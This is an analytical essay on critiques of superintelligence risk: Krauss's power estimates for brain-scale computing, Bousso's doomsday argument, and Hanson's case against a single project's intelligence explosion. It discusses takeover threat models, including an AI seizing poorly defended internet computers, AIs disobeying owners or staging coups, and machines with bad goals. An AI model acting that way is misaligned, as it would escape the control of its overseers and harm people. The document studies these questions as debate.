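However, Nordhaus's desktop looks too efficient, since it would perform 133 billion operations per second per watt. Anders Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, mentions a powerful graphics card of the time, the Titan X, that managed about 25 billion. Supercomputers did worse. The leader of the November 2015 efficiency ranking reached 7 billion, according to TOP500's *Shoubu Supercomputer in Japan Repeats as the Most Energy-Efficient on Green500 List* (2015). The average machine in the June 2016 ranking reached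 only 1.1 billion, according to insideHPC's *Riken's Shoubu Supercomputer Leads Green500 List* (2016). At that average, 10¹⁸ operations per second would take about 900 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor but still about 11,000 times less than 10 terawatts.

Estimates of the brain's computing power vary even more than estimates of the hardware. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His main method was to count signals between neurons. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and each receives 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not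 that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at under 10%. He described these as back-of-the-envelope figures in a field without a consensus. Some other estimates are higher, such as the maximum of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ given in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025).

Counting parts can also give a badly wrong estimate, as Carlsmith showed with a computer chip. NVIDIA's V100 has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks 10⁹ times a second. Someone who did not understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. The chip performs about 10¹⁴, 200,000 times fewer.

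Krauss may have made a mistake of this kind. Sandberg tried to reconstruct the brain capacity behind the 10 terawatts and got between 4 × 10²⁰ and 10²² operations per second, depending on the hardware. The only published estimate he found in that range was by the philosopher Paul Thagard, who suggested that the brain's computing elements might be as small as individual protein molecules. Sandberg found this hard to believe because a graphics card could already transcribe speech fairly well. On Krauss's numbers, such a card had about a hundred-billionth of the brain's capacity.

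### The same sum with other hardware

The table repeats the calculation for Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ and Nordhaus's 10¹⁸. The last two rows use recent machines. KAIROS, at the University of Toulouse, led the June 2026 efficiency ranking (TOP500 2026). The DGX B300, an AI server, performs 72 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 14.5 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA.

| Hardware | Operations per second per watt | Power for 10¹⁵ | Power for 10¹⁸ |
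|---|---|---|---|
| Average ranked supercomputer, 2016 | 1.1 billion | 900 kW | 900 MW |
| Shoubu supercomputer, 2015 | 7 billion | 142 kW | 142 MW |
| Titan X graphics card, 2015 | 25 billion | 40 kW | 40 MW |
| Nordhaus's desktop, 2017 | 133 billion | 7.5 kW | 7.5 MW |
| KAIROS supercomputer, 2026 | 73 billion | 14 kW | 14 MW |
| DGX B300 AI server | 5,000 billion | 200 W | 200 kW |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The supercomputer rankings measure calculations with 64-bit numbers, while the AI server's figure is a maximum for 8-bit numbers, which are much less precise but adequate for many neural networks. That figure probably also assumes that the chips can skip many multiplications by zero, and without that shortcut the server would need about twice the power. None of the rows shows whether the machine has enough memory, or can move data fast enough, to do what a brain does.

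Even so, no row is close to 10 terawatts. Krauss's figure is between ten thousand and a billion times too high, judging by the four rows with hardware from his time.

Krauss's estimate of 120 years is less far off than his power figure, because correcting a millionfold error in the power removes only 20 doublings. His method gives about 20 doublings, or 59 years, with Nordhaus's 7.5 megawatts, and 14 doublings, or 41 years, with Shoubu and the lower brain estimate. Someone who accepted Krauss's reasoning but corrected the numbers would have expected computers to match the brain's efficiency some time between the 2050s and the 2080s.

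The three-year doubling has held up well. Between November 2015 and June 2026, the top figure in the efficiency ranking rose from 7 to 73 billion operations per second per watt, a tenfold gain and a doubling every 3.1 years. Sandberg had objected to the three-year doubling, citing Koomey's law, an observed trend in which the energy cost of an operation halves every 1.57 years. At that rate, the gain would have been about a hundredfold.

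AI hardware improved much faster, by a factor of roughly 100 to 200 between the Titan X and the DGX B300, in large part because designers used less precise numbers. Krauss could hardly have foreseen that from the supercomputer trend. The brain consumes about 20 watts, according to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026). If 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match it, the current server needs about ten times as much power for the same computation. Closing that gap would take three or four doublings in efficiency, or about 13 if the brain needs 10¹⁸ operations per second.

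### Cost, wattage and architecture

Krauss claims in this paragraph that matching the brain's computation would take a lot of power, that computers will not rival the brain until they use about as little power as it does, and that they must change radically first.

Brain-scale computing was expensive in 2015, but much less so than Krauss thought. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, his 10 terawatts would cost a billion dollars an hour, and nobody could generate that much power. Nordhaus's 7.5 megawatts would cost $750 an hour, and Shoubu's 142 kilowatts, for the lower brain estimate, would cost $14. The two smaller sums were within reach of a government or a large company, though they leave out the hardware, which was far more expensive than the electricity.

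Nothing in the calculation supports the claim about wattage. An animal has to find its food and carry its brain around, so natural selection favored brains that save energy. A computer can sit beside a power station, and its owners only need the work to be worth more than the electricity bill. They may accept a power consumption thousands of times higher than a brain's if the machine is faster or does something that no person can. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, performs 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second on about 30 megawatts, according to figures in insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025). Its owners evidently considered it worth running at that power rather than waiting for a machine that needed only 10 watts.

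Dropping this requirement cuts the wait from 120 years to 60, even if one accepts all of Krauss's numbers. A computer that starts at 10 terawatts needs 20 doublings of energy efficiency to get down to 10 megawatts, a third of El Capitan's consumption. The remaining 60 years only make the machine cheaper to run.

Sandberg, an Oxford researcher who had written a report on brain emulation with Bostrom, also argued that the energy needed for a mental task depends on how it is done. Sorting a list of a thousand items takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds, because the person uses billions of neurons and slow, deliberate steps for something that needs very little computation. A detailed simulation of one neuron takes about 1,200 operations per millisecond, while a simplified model that behaves much the same takes 13. A machine that copied the brain cell by cell might have to do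 much of the brain's computation, but an AI designed differently need not. Sandberg concluded that the brain proves only that a system this efficient can exist, and that other systems might do the same tasks with far more energy or far less.

This argument removes Krauss's reason for expecting a long delay but, as Sandberg acknowledged, it also means that nobody can forecast the arrival of human-level AI by predicting when computers will reach a certain speed. Nordhaus expected supercomputers to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2017, although his own growth rate of 82% a year pointed to 2020. Five machines had done so by November 2026, according to TOP500 (2026), but that speed alone did not make them able to think, because developers still had to find the right software and train it.

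Krauss's claim about architecture is harder to judge because he did not say what would count as a radical change. AI has moved from general-purpose processors to chips that carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications in parallel, but this change was well under way when he wrote. The 40 most efficient supercomputers of November 2015 all used accelerators, which are extra chips of this kind. The AI servers of 2026 are still digital silicon machines, and their chips developed directly from the graphics cards of 2015. Raw speed did not require even the move to accelerators, since the fastest supercomputer of November 2026, China's LineShine, has none.

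Bostrom's argument does not require consciousness, and Sandberg also thought it probably irrelevant. Krauss could still reply that he was talking about machines that rival human consciousness, and he may be right that language models don't. Even a 120-year delay would not have solved the control problem, though it would have been a good reason to spend less on it in 2015.

### What physics does limit

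There is a lower bound on the energy that ordinary computing requires. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Most steps in a conventional computer erase information. When a computer adds 2 and 3 and keeps only the 5, for example, nobody can recover the original numbers from the result.

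Chips are still far from this limit. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the energy of a single switching event in a modern computer at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a few thousand times the minimum. A complete arithmetic operation uses much more energy because it involves many such events and also moves data. Shoubu used 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per operation. Even if each operation erased only one bit, Shoubu's successors could double energy efficiency at most 36 times before reaching Landauer's limit at room temperature.

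Krauss was therefore right that 40 doublings would require a different way of computing. One candidate is reversible computing, which escapes the limit because it erases no information. Another is very cold computers, since the limit falls with temperature, although cooling them also takes energy.

However, the same limit casts doubt on his 10 terawatts. With that much power, machines as efficient as Shoubu would perform 7 × 10²² operations per second. A brain that runs on 10 watts at body temperature can erase at most about 3.4 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each of its operations erases at least one bit, it cannot match those machines, and Krauss's gap is too large by a factor of at least 20. He could avoid this problem by assuming much less efficient computers. Sandberg's average for all the world's computers was 25 billionths of a joule per operation, which would keep the brain within the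 limit. But that average corresponds to a total consumption of 2.5 terawatts, close to all the electricity the world generated at the time, so the average is surely too high.

Landauer's principle allows a computer to match the brain on a few watts. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* takes its high estimate of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, assumes each operation erases 128 bits, and calculates a minimum of 2.4 watts. Engineers are nowhere near building such a machine and may never do so.

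### Electricity for many machines

Krauss asked how much power one artificial mind would need. By late 2026 electricity does limit AI, but mainly because companies want to run so many chips at once. A developer may want to run thousands or millions of copies of a trained model. Training adds to the demand, and Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture but took 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

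*全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the AI hardware now installed is equivalent to more than 15 million NVIDIA H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 15 million of them would use about 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. The true figure could be higher, because servers have other parts and data centres need cooling, or lower, because newer chips do more work per watt and do not always run at full power. Either way, it is about a thousandth of what Krauss thought a single brain-scale computer would need. An H100 performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so all this hardware has the raw speed of about 15 million brains on Carlsmith's estimate, or 15,000 on Nordhaus's.

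Epoch AI also finds that the computing power companies add each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If chip efficiency doubles every three years, as Krauss assumed, the electricity needed for new hardware still roughly doubles each year. If efficiency doubles every 18 months, the electricity needed grows by more than half each year. Power stations and grid connections take years to build, so electricity supply may well slow the expansion of AI long before Landauer's limit matters.

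## Raphael Bousso's probability argument against a long machine future

The Berkeley physicist Raphael Bousso wrote very little about machines in his answer to Edge, *It Is Easy To Predict The Future* (2015). He used one assumption about probability to argue that neither people nor thinking machines are likely to have a very long future on Earth.

### The bet

The typicality assumption is that we should reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers. Bousso chose the class of intelligent beings. He required a general criterion that we happen to meet, so that nobody can tailor the class to make us special. His argument then runs like this:

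1. The chance that a random human is among the first 0.1% of all humans who ever live is 0.1%.
2. The chance that we are among the first 0.1% of all intelligent objects, human or artificial, is similarly tiny.
3. If humans lasted for many millions of years, or if a much larger or longer-lived civilisation of machines replaced them, we would be among the very first intelligent observers on Earth.
4. Both futures are therefore extremely unlikely.

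Bousso inferred "our likely demise in the next million years". He added that we cannot tell from typicality whether AI will cause it, because "there is no shortage of doomsday scenarios". So he belongs neither with the physicists who warned about AI nor with those who were unworried.

Bousso conceded that people who lived ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion by reasoning this way. But if all humans who ever live bet that they are not among the first 0.1%, 99.9% of them win. Conclusive evidence that civilisation will continue at its present size for a billion years would change the odds, but nobody has such evidence. He also applied the argument to other planets. Civilisations there may be numerous but short-lived, in which case their signals would rarely reach us while we are listening.

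### Carter, Leslie, Gott and Vilenkin

Philosophers call this reasoning the doomsday argument. The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989, and the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found a version independently in 1993. Bousso credited Gott and the cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin, whose "principle of mediocrity" treats our civilisation as randomly chosen from all civilisations.

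The physicist Ken Olum sets out Gott's method in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000). If we observe something at a random moment of its existence, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls outside the first and last 2.5%, in which case its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that means between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. Gott also applied the method to births. With about 70 billion people born so far, he got at most 2.7 trillion more, which would take 19,000 years at the current birth rate. Counting births instead of years therefore lowers the upper limit by a factor of about 400.

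Bousso did not show how he arrived at a million years. Gott's rule gives a 200,000-year-old species a five-in-six chance of ending within that time, which fits the word "likely". Counting births instead of years, at the current birth rate, raises the chance to about 99.95%.

Gott's rule leaves out everything else that people know about the risks. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), a book about this kind of reasoning, Bostrom imagines terrorists who plan to blow up Stonehenge and have already loaded the explosives into a truck. They would be foolish to use the monument's age to estimate how much longer it will stand. Leslie's version avoids this mistake by starting from a prior probability, meaning the probability someone would assign before considering their own place in history.

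### A worked example

Suppose there are only two possible futures. In the short one, 2 × 10¹¹ humans ever live and nothing succeeds them. In the long one, there are 2 × 10¹⁴ observers, most of them machines. An optimist gives the short future a prior probability of 1% and the long one 99%.

Each of us is very roughly the 10¹¹th human. If we are random members of the class, every position in the sequence is equally likely, so the chance of having any particular birth rank is one divided by the total:

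P(rank | short) = 1 / (2 × 10¹¹)

P(rank | long) = 1 / (2 × 10¹⁴)

A birth rank near 10¹¹ is 1,000 times as probable in the short future. By Bayes' theorem, the odds change by the same factor:

(1 / 99) × 1,000 ≈ 10.1

Odds of 10.1 to 1 equal a probability of about 91%, so the optimist now expects the short future despite having learned nothing new about wars, diseases or machines.

The result depends heavily on the prior but not on the exact birth rank, as long as that rank is below both totals. Someone who initially gave the short future one chance in a million would end at about 0.1% and could still expect a long one. Bousso stated no prior, so his "extremely unlikely" holds only for readers who did not start out almost certain of a long future.

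### Whether existing is evidence

Olum thought that this calculation leaves out the fact that you exist. If the long future has 1,000 times as many observers, you had 1,000 times as many chances to exist. The self-indication assumption therefore weights each hypothesis by its number of observers. The philosopher Dennis Dieks had the idea before Olum, who defended it at length.

| Evidence taken into account | Short future | Long future |
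|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1% | 99% |
| Birth rank | 91% | 9% |
| Existence | 0.001% | 99.999% |
| Existence and birth rank | 1% | 99% |

Weighting by the self-indication assumption multiplies the odds of the long future by 1,000, and taking account of birth rank divides them by 1,000. The two effects cancel exactly whatever the two totals are, so anyone who accepts the assumption can ignore the doomsday argument.

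Olum illustrates the disagreement with a fair coin. God tosses it and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. By Leslie's reasoning, the probability of heads is now 99%. Olum puts it at 50%, because there are ten ways to be in those rooms with heads and ten ways with tails.

However, the self-indication assumption also leads to an odd result. In *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković describe physicists about to test two equally good theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A "presumptuous philosopher" tells them the experiment is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true. Olum accepted that the philosopher would be right if the theories started out equally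 probable, but suggested that very large universes might deserve a low prior. Bostrom and Ćirković replied with two universes of the same size, one more densely populated than the other, so that any penalty for size would apply equally to both.

The doomsday argument has the same fault, according to *The Noonday Argument* (2021), because people who use it also become extremely certain about things they have never observed. In Olum's example, astronomers put the chance that a nearby star will explode at 90%, and people resolve to colonise space if it does. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by 1,000, doomsday reasoning lowers the chance of an explosion to below 1%, even if the star's fate was already settled and the light had not yet reached Earth. A plan made on Earth cannot affect whether the star explodes, so this is a good reason to distrust the argument.

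Bostrom rejected both the self-indication assumption and the doomsday conclusion. He argued that the class of observers people should compare themselves with can depend on what they know at the time. The doomsday calculation requires a particular choice of class, which people are free to reject.

### Whether machines belong to the class

This choice matters a great deal for AI. Olum shows why with another coin toss, in which heads produces ten humans and tails produces the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees. By this reasoning, a human in one of the first ten rooms should be nearly certain of heads if chimpanzees count as observers and undecided if they do not, even though everyone in those rooms already knows they are human.

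The same argument works with machines instead of chimpanzees. Suppose that the long future in the worked example has 2 × 10¹¹ humans, as the short future does, and that all its other possible observers are machines. If machines count as observers, the probability of the short future rises to 91%. If they do not, both futures have the same number of observers, and the probability stays at 1%.

Bousso included machines in his argument by speaking of intelligent objects, "human or artificial". *Anthropic Bias* lists superintelligent computers among the borderline cases for membership in the reference class. It adds that if our successors belong to a different class, the argument may show only that they will replace us before many more humans have lived. On that reading, Bousso's premise supports the machine takeover he used it to rule out.

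Counting the machines is also difficult. A single machine that ran for a billion years would add one observer but an enormous amount of observing time. Bostrom's singleton could be such a machine.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, counted conscious experience instead of individuals. He noted that humans are far from typical if every individual counts equally, because other animals vastly outnumber them, so he gave larger minds more weight to make humans typical. Superintelligent machines would then dominate the total and make humans atypical, so he concluded that we will probably not build them. This conclusion goes further than Bousso's, and the argument fails if the machines are not conscious or if people build only a few small ones. Pereira acknowledged that he had not identified any particular obstacle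 to building them.

The statistician Brendon Brewer and colleagues Lewis and Goodman (2026) argue in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that the choice of reference class does not affect the substantive conclusions, provided that the class is large enough for the question. A question about machines would therefore need a class that includes them, as Bousso's does. One can estimate both the future of *Homo sapiens* and that of the whole genus *Homo*, and in each case larger totals become less probable in proportion to their size. Brewer and colleagues describe this effect as mild and easily outweighed by strong prior knowledge. It is mild when the totals differ by a factor of two or three, but the futures Bousso compares differ by much more.

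### Whether we are a random sample

Bousso defended random sampling as central to the scientific method. According to quantum theory, the electron in a hydrogen atom has a tiny chance of being a mile from its proton, but physicists who find an electron do not seriously suspect that it belongs to an atom a mile away. More generally, they reject a hypothesis if it makes their results very improbable. Bousso argued that they are thereby betting that they are not highly atypical observers.

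He had made the case more fully with two co-authors. Bousso, Freivogel and Yang (2007), in *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure*, consider an experiment that would give a certain result with a very small probability ε if a theory is true. If L laboratories in the universe run it, the chance that at least one of them gets this result is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴸ

If a theory gives a result a one-in-a-million chance in each laboratory, and ten million laboratories run the experiment, the chance that at least one of them gets it is 99.995%. A physicist who gets that result can therefore reject the theory only by treating their own laboratory as a random one. Otherwise they would first have to know how many other laboratories exist, which Bousso and colleagues thought would put an end to experimental science.

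They were answering Hartle and Srednicki's *Are We Typical?* (2007), which had called random sampling a "selection fallacy". Hartle and Srednicki considered a theory that predicts intelligent beings in the atmosphere of Jupiter who greatly outnumber humans. They found it absurd to reject the theory just because it would make humans untypical. They argued that nobody picked us at random from the inhabitants of the solar system, and that we know we exist and are human but have no data about Jupiter.

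*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) offers evidence that we are typical, which anyone can collect in a few minutes by comparing their own country of birth, blood type and hair colour with world figures. Readers usually find themselves in the larger groups. But this compares them only with people alive now, so it cannot show that we are typical of people or machines that do not yet exist.

The same gap weakens Bousso's defence. Laboratories that run the same experiment start with the same information and differ only in their results. Future machines are not repeating anything we do, and whether they will exist is the question. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant* (2022) supports a similar distinction. Scientists have to assume that repeated measurements are typical of what they are studying, and the better-motivated typicality assumptions in cosmology are of this kind.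 One can therefore accept the hydrogen example and still refuse the bet about the future.

The statistician Radford Neal does not use sampling in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). He takes as evidence only that someone exists with all of a given person's knowledge, including their memories. Your birth rank then only rules out totals smaller than itself, so the probability of the short future in the example stays at 1%. Brewer and colleagues object that his method leads to a version of the presumptuous philosopher. Under one set of assumptions, a prisoner who knew nothing about astronomy could become almost certain, just from existing, that our galaxy is full of life.

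### What it would mean for superintelligence

Even if the typicality assumption is right, machines could still surpass people within decades. A superintelligence that killed everyone and broke down a century later would leave us fairly typical, so Bousso's argument does not count against it. The argument counts equally against a singleton that fills the galaxy with machine minds and against a future in which people solve the control problem and flourish for millions of years with the help of machines.

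The argument also does not lower the danger from AI relative to other dangers. Suppose that half of the 1% in the worked example comes from AI disasters and half from everything else. The update raises each half from 0.5% to about 45%. Judging whether AI's share should be half requires ordinary evidence about takeoff speeds and the goals machines would have, neither of which Bousso discussed. AI progress since 2015 is evidence of that kind and may change the priors, but it cannot test a forecast about the next million years.

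Leslie hoped that people who raised their estimate of the risks because of the doomsday argument would do more to reduce them. He did not see the argument as a reason for despair.

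## Robin Hanson's objection that no single project could outgrow the world

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, accepted more of Bostrom's argument than most critics did. He expected machines to become better than people at almost all mental tasks, and thought economic growth might then speed up greatly. But he did not believe in a local explosion, in which one project starts with a tiny share of the world's resources and outmatches everyone else within weeks. If he was right, a singleton is unlikely to arise this way, and a machine with bad goals would face many others of similar ability.

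Hanson made the objection in *I Still Don't Get Foom*, a July 2014 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He considered it the big problem with Bostrom's book, but only two of the few dozen reviews he had read mentioned it.

### Modules, trade and a medieval blacksmith

Hanson defined intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Most tasks use many of the brain's modules, which are specialised parts that evolution has refined. Because different tasks share some modules, he thought people with good modules would tend to do well at all of them, even if the quality of each module varies independently. This was enough, in his view, to explain why some people are generally cleverer than others. There need not be a single ingredient of intelligence that a researcher could isolate and increase. Human modules are also much like those of other primates. Hanson thought they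 differed just enough to let people pass on innovations through culture, which put humans ahead of other primates.

Programmers have built up libraries of modules too, and they improve old modules, add new ones and look for new ways to combine them. Much of this work is repetitive, because a module that works in one setting often fails in another and programmers have to write a slightly different version. A team that finds an improvement usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets other people build on the improvement. Hanson expected software to get better in this way as hardware became cheaper, and thought that it might rival human abilities "in centuries".

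Bostrom instead pictured one system that climbs far above human level while the rest of the world stands almost still. Hanson objected that to outgrow the world, the project would have to become better at software innovation than everyone else combined, and everyone else is already innovating as well as they can. Using better software to write better software would give the project little advantage if outsiders could do the same. The project could keep its improvements secret, but it would then lose the revenue from selling them.

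Hanson considered several possible sources of such an advantage:

- **Better modules.** A system that innovates well across many fields probably needs thousands of good modules. He thought improving that many took far more innovation than a project the size of those that built the first nuclear weapons and rockets could produce.
- **A better architecture,** meaning the overall design of the system. In his nine years as an AI researcher, Hanson never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. Getting many details right mattered more, and most software progress had to wait for cheaper hardware.
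- **A theory of intelligence.** He doubted that there was much useful theory to find. A project that wanted to be much better at learning would have to be better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.
- **Being digital.** Bostrom listed advantages that digital minds have over human ones, but all software shares them, so they do not favour any one project.

Hanson then imagined someone in the year 1000 who knows that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith who forges himself an industry, waves it about in the city square and commands everyone to bow down. But industry needed thousands of inventions, and thousands of people in thousands of places to use them. The analogy works well against the idea of dominance by a single inventor but less well against dominance by a larger group, since the first countries to industrialise went on to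 conquer much of the world.

Hanson made one exception, for brain emulation, which is software that copies a particular human brain in enough detail to behave like it. An emulation that almost works is not very useful, so the last improvement could bring a sudden, large gain. He explained that a working emulation would move a lot of intelligence from people to machines at once, without anyone having to invent it piece by piece.

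In November 2014 he added that Bostrom had written thoughtfully about what to do in a local explosion but had given no argument for expecting one. That is a little unfair, because Bostrom did argue that a takeoff would be fast, and he expected rival projects to be years apart, as countries were in building their first nuclear weapons. But he said much less about why the rest of the world would not share in the gains.

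### How much faster the project would have to grow

A small growth model shows what Hanson's question involves. Let A be the project's capacity to innovate and produce, W everyone else's, and a and w their growth rates. After a time t,

A/W = (A₀/W₀) × e^((a − w)t)

where A₀ and W₀ are the starting values. Only the difference between the growth rates matters. If better software raises both rates equally, the project's share of the world stays constant, however fast everything grows.

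Suppose the project starts with a hundred-thousandth of the world's capacity, roughly the share a billion dollars represents in a world economy of a hundred trillion. To match the rest of the world, it must double 16.6 more times than the rest of the world does. The table uses Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years.

| Time to match the rest of the world | Project's doubling time | Growth rate compared with the world's |
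|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 1.7 days | 3,250 times |
| 1 year | 22 days | 250 times |
| 10 years | 7 months | 26 times |

The project must also keep most of its gains to itself. Suppose that each improvement raises the project's growth rate by some amount and everyone else's by a fraction λ of that amount. Leaving ordinary growth aside, by the time the project catches up, the rest of the world has grown by a factor of

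100,000^(λ/(1 − λ))

If a tenth of each gain leaks out, the rest of the world grows 3.6-fold in the meantime. If half leaks out, it grows 100,000-fold, and if nine tenths leak out, it grows 10⁴⁵-fold, which is physically absurd. So a small project could take over only if its gains were both enormous and mostly private.

The model leaves out the possibility that a project could win with much less than half the world's capacity if it had a decisive weapon, or that it could steal capacity instead of growing it. The number of extra doublings a project needs also depends on its starting share, and a company that already has 1% of the world's capacity needs only 6.6.

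The most important omission is delay. Suppose that every improvement eventually reaches everyone, but that rivals always get it six months late. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(delay / doubling time)

If capacity doubles every fifteen years, a six-month lead puts a project about 2% ahead of its nearest rival. If it doubles every three months, the leader has four times as much capacity, and if it doubles every two weeks, about 8,000 times as much. Hanson's conclusion therefore holds only if improvements spread quickly relative to growth. This is also why Bostrom links fast takeoffs to single winners. The blogger Bayesian Investor noted the connection in a *Book review* the same month, writing that takeoff speed was pretty much the only reason for disagreeing with Bostrom about a winner-take-all outcome.

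In a review, Bayesian Investor wanted Bostrom to take the outside view, which means forecasting from how similar past cases turned out. The review also describes a small project that did surprise the experts. Tim Berners-Lee created the web, a worldwide hypertext system, while the leading hypertext researchers barely noticed. Very few people made this big advance, but others could copy it, so Berners-Lee's early lead did not give him control of the internet.

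### What Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in 2008

Hanson had first put his question to Yudkowsky in November 2008, in posts collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. He imagined a company called UberTool that asks investors for millions of dollars to develop a set of tools that each help improve the others. UberTool plans to keep its main improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

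The closest real case Hanson knew of to his hypothetical UberTool was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate hypertext, video conferencing and the mouse. The team understood the most powerful invention of the century earlier than almost anyone and worked on the kind of feedback loop that UberTool needs. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

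Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop left out the most important part, the brains of the team. An AI that wrote a better method for storing and retrieving memories could replace the old method in its own code and approach the next problem with a better memory. Scientists who discover a better way to do research still have the same neurons afterwards. Yudkowsky thought people underrate this difference because they can see their own knowledge but not the algorithms in their brains that use it.

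Yudkowsky's evidence was human evolution. Natural selection works without insight and under roughly constant pressure, so if better brains had become steadily harder to find, later steps should have taken much longer than earlier ones. But *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long to evolve from *Homo erectus* as *Homo erectus* took to evolve from *Homo habilis*. The human brain is also only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size. Yudkowsky inferred that returns to better brain design had not diminished up to the human level, and he expected that an AI redesigning itself would do better than evolution.

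This is a good argument about speed, but it does not show that the gains would stay within one project, and neither does *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. High returns raise *a* in the growth model, but a project overtakes the world only if *w* does not rise as well.

Humans did overtake all other species, though. Hanson explained this by listing factors that make competitors more or less unequal, such as how much they differ in resources, how far success depends on a few crucial choices, and how easily information leaks. Early in the history of life, one form seems to have eliminated every other. Farming and industry produced less extreme winners, and Hanson thought this was mainly because neighbours could copy them. Chimpanzees could not copy the human brain in the way that a company can copy a rival by hiring its engineers.

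Yudkowsky accepted the factors on the list and added some that point the other way. Competitors with very different designs find it harder to use each other's improvements, and projects with different values have less reason to share than fellow scientists do. An AI could also take over the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. It would then get ahead without innovating faster than its competitors, and Hanson's 2014 post does not answer this point.

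Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind hard to build. Hanson admired Cyc, a long-running project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky considered it hopeless and said that a million programmers would not make it dangerous unless they changed its architecture. Hanson replied that nobody could be sure which weak abilities would lead to stronger ones. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities. He argued that nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities and design one worth trillions more than New York, because cities work well through many details that depend on one another. He thought the same was true of minds.

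### A fast takeoff without a single winner

Later writers on AI safety often gave up the idea of a sudden jump but still expected very rapid change. Paul Christiano, in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far faster than any growth in economic history, and would count as moderate in Bostrom's terms.

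*When will computers be smarter than humans?* includes Hanson's estimate that the economy could double every few months once human-level AI is as cheap to hire as people are. A typical factory already produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The economy cannot double that fast today because factories cannot make the people who run them, but factories with AI workers could make everything they need. William Nordhaus studied whether economic data already showed such an acceleration.

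In March 2023 Hanson added that, judging by earlier transitions, the shift to this new kind of growth would probably last about a decade. He thought that was plenty of time for ordinary testing to reveal machines with bad goals. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply from the same month, questions this reliance on past transitions. It argues that economic trends would not help predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York could cause human extinction, and that one would need to work out what the bomb does. It proposes the same approach for a superintelligent machine, which might build its own economy from scratch.

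Hanson answered in the comments that this assumes what it should prove. A system becomes superintelligent only after the explosion, so its superintelligence cannot explain why its owners failed to notice and control the early growth. Another commenter argued that owners could fail to do so even without superintelligence, because developers had no good measure of which abilities are dangerous and nothing that would automatically stop training when a system acquired them. This is a stronger reply than the one about the bomb, but it explains only how one company could lose control of a system. A local explosion also requires that company's rivals to be far behind.

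Hanson argued in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) that a local explosion needs three rare conditions: a very uneven advance, a technology that improves a wide range of abilities, and one project keeping a powerful technology secret for long. If each had a one in ten chance and they were independent, the combined chance would be one in a thousand. A commenter objected that the first two go together, because a system that can improve itself would probably advance in a jump. If a jump made broad improvement 50% likely, the combined chance would rise to one in 200, which is still low. These figures are only illustrative, and secrecy matters less if growth is so fast that a few weeks' head start is enough.

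### Why not wait?

Hanson's objection led him to argue in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) that people can deal with most AI problems as they appear if many suppliers sell systems of similar ability that improve gradually. A taxi firm whose scheduling system stopped sending cars would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran a firm or an army might stop obeying its owners, but people already know about coups and have ways of preventing them. Competition between AIs would limit the harm any one could do, and liability insurance could cover accidents.

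He also thought early work would be wasteful. In a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to build a field of study for nuclear war or social media addiction. They would know too little about the technology to make progress. Money saved now would pay for more research later, when there were real systems to examine.

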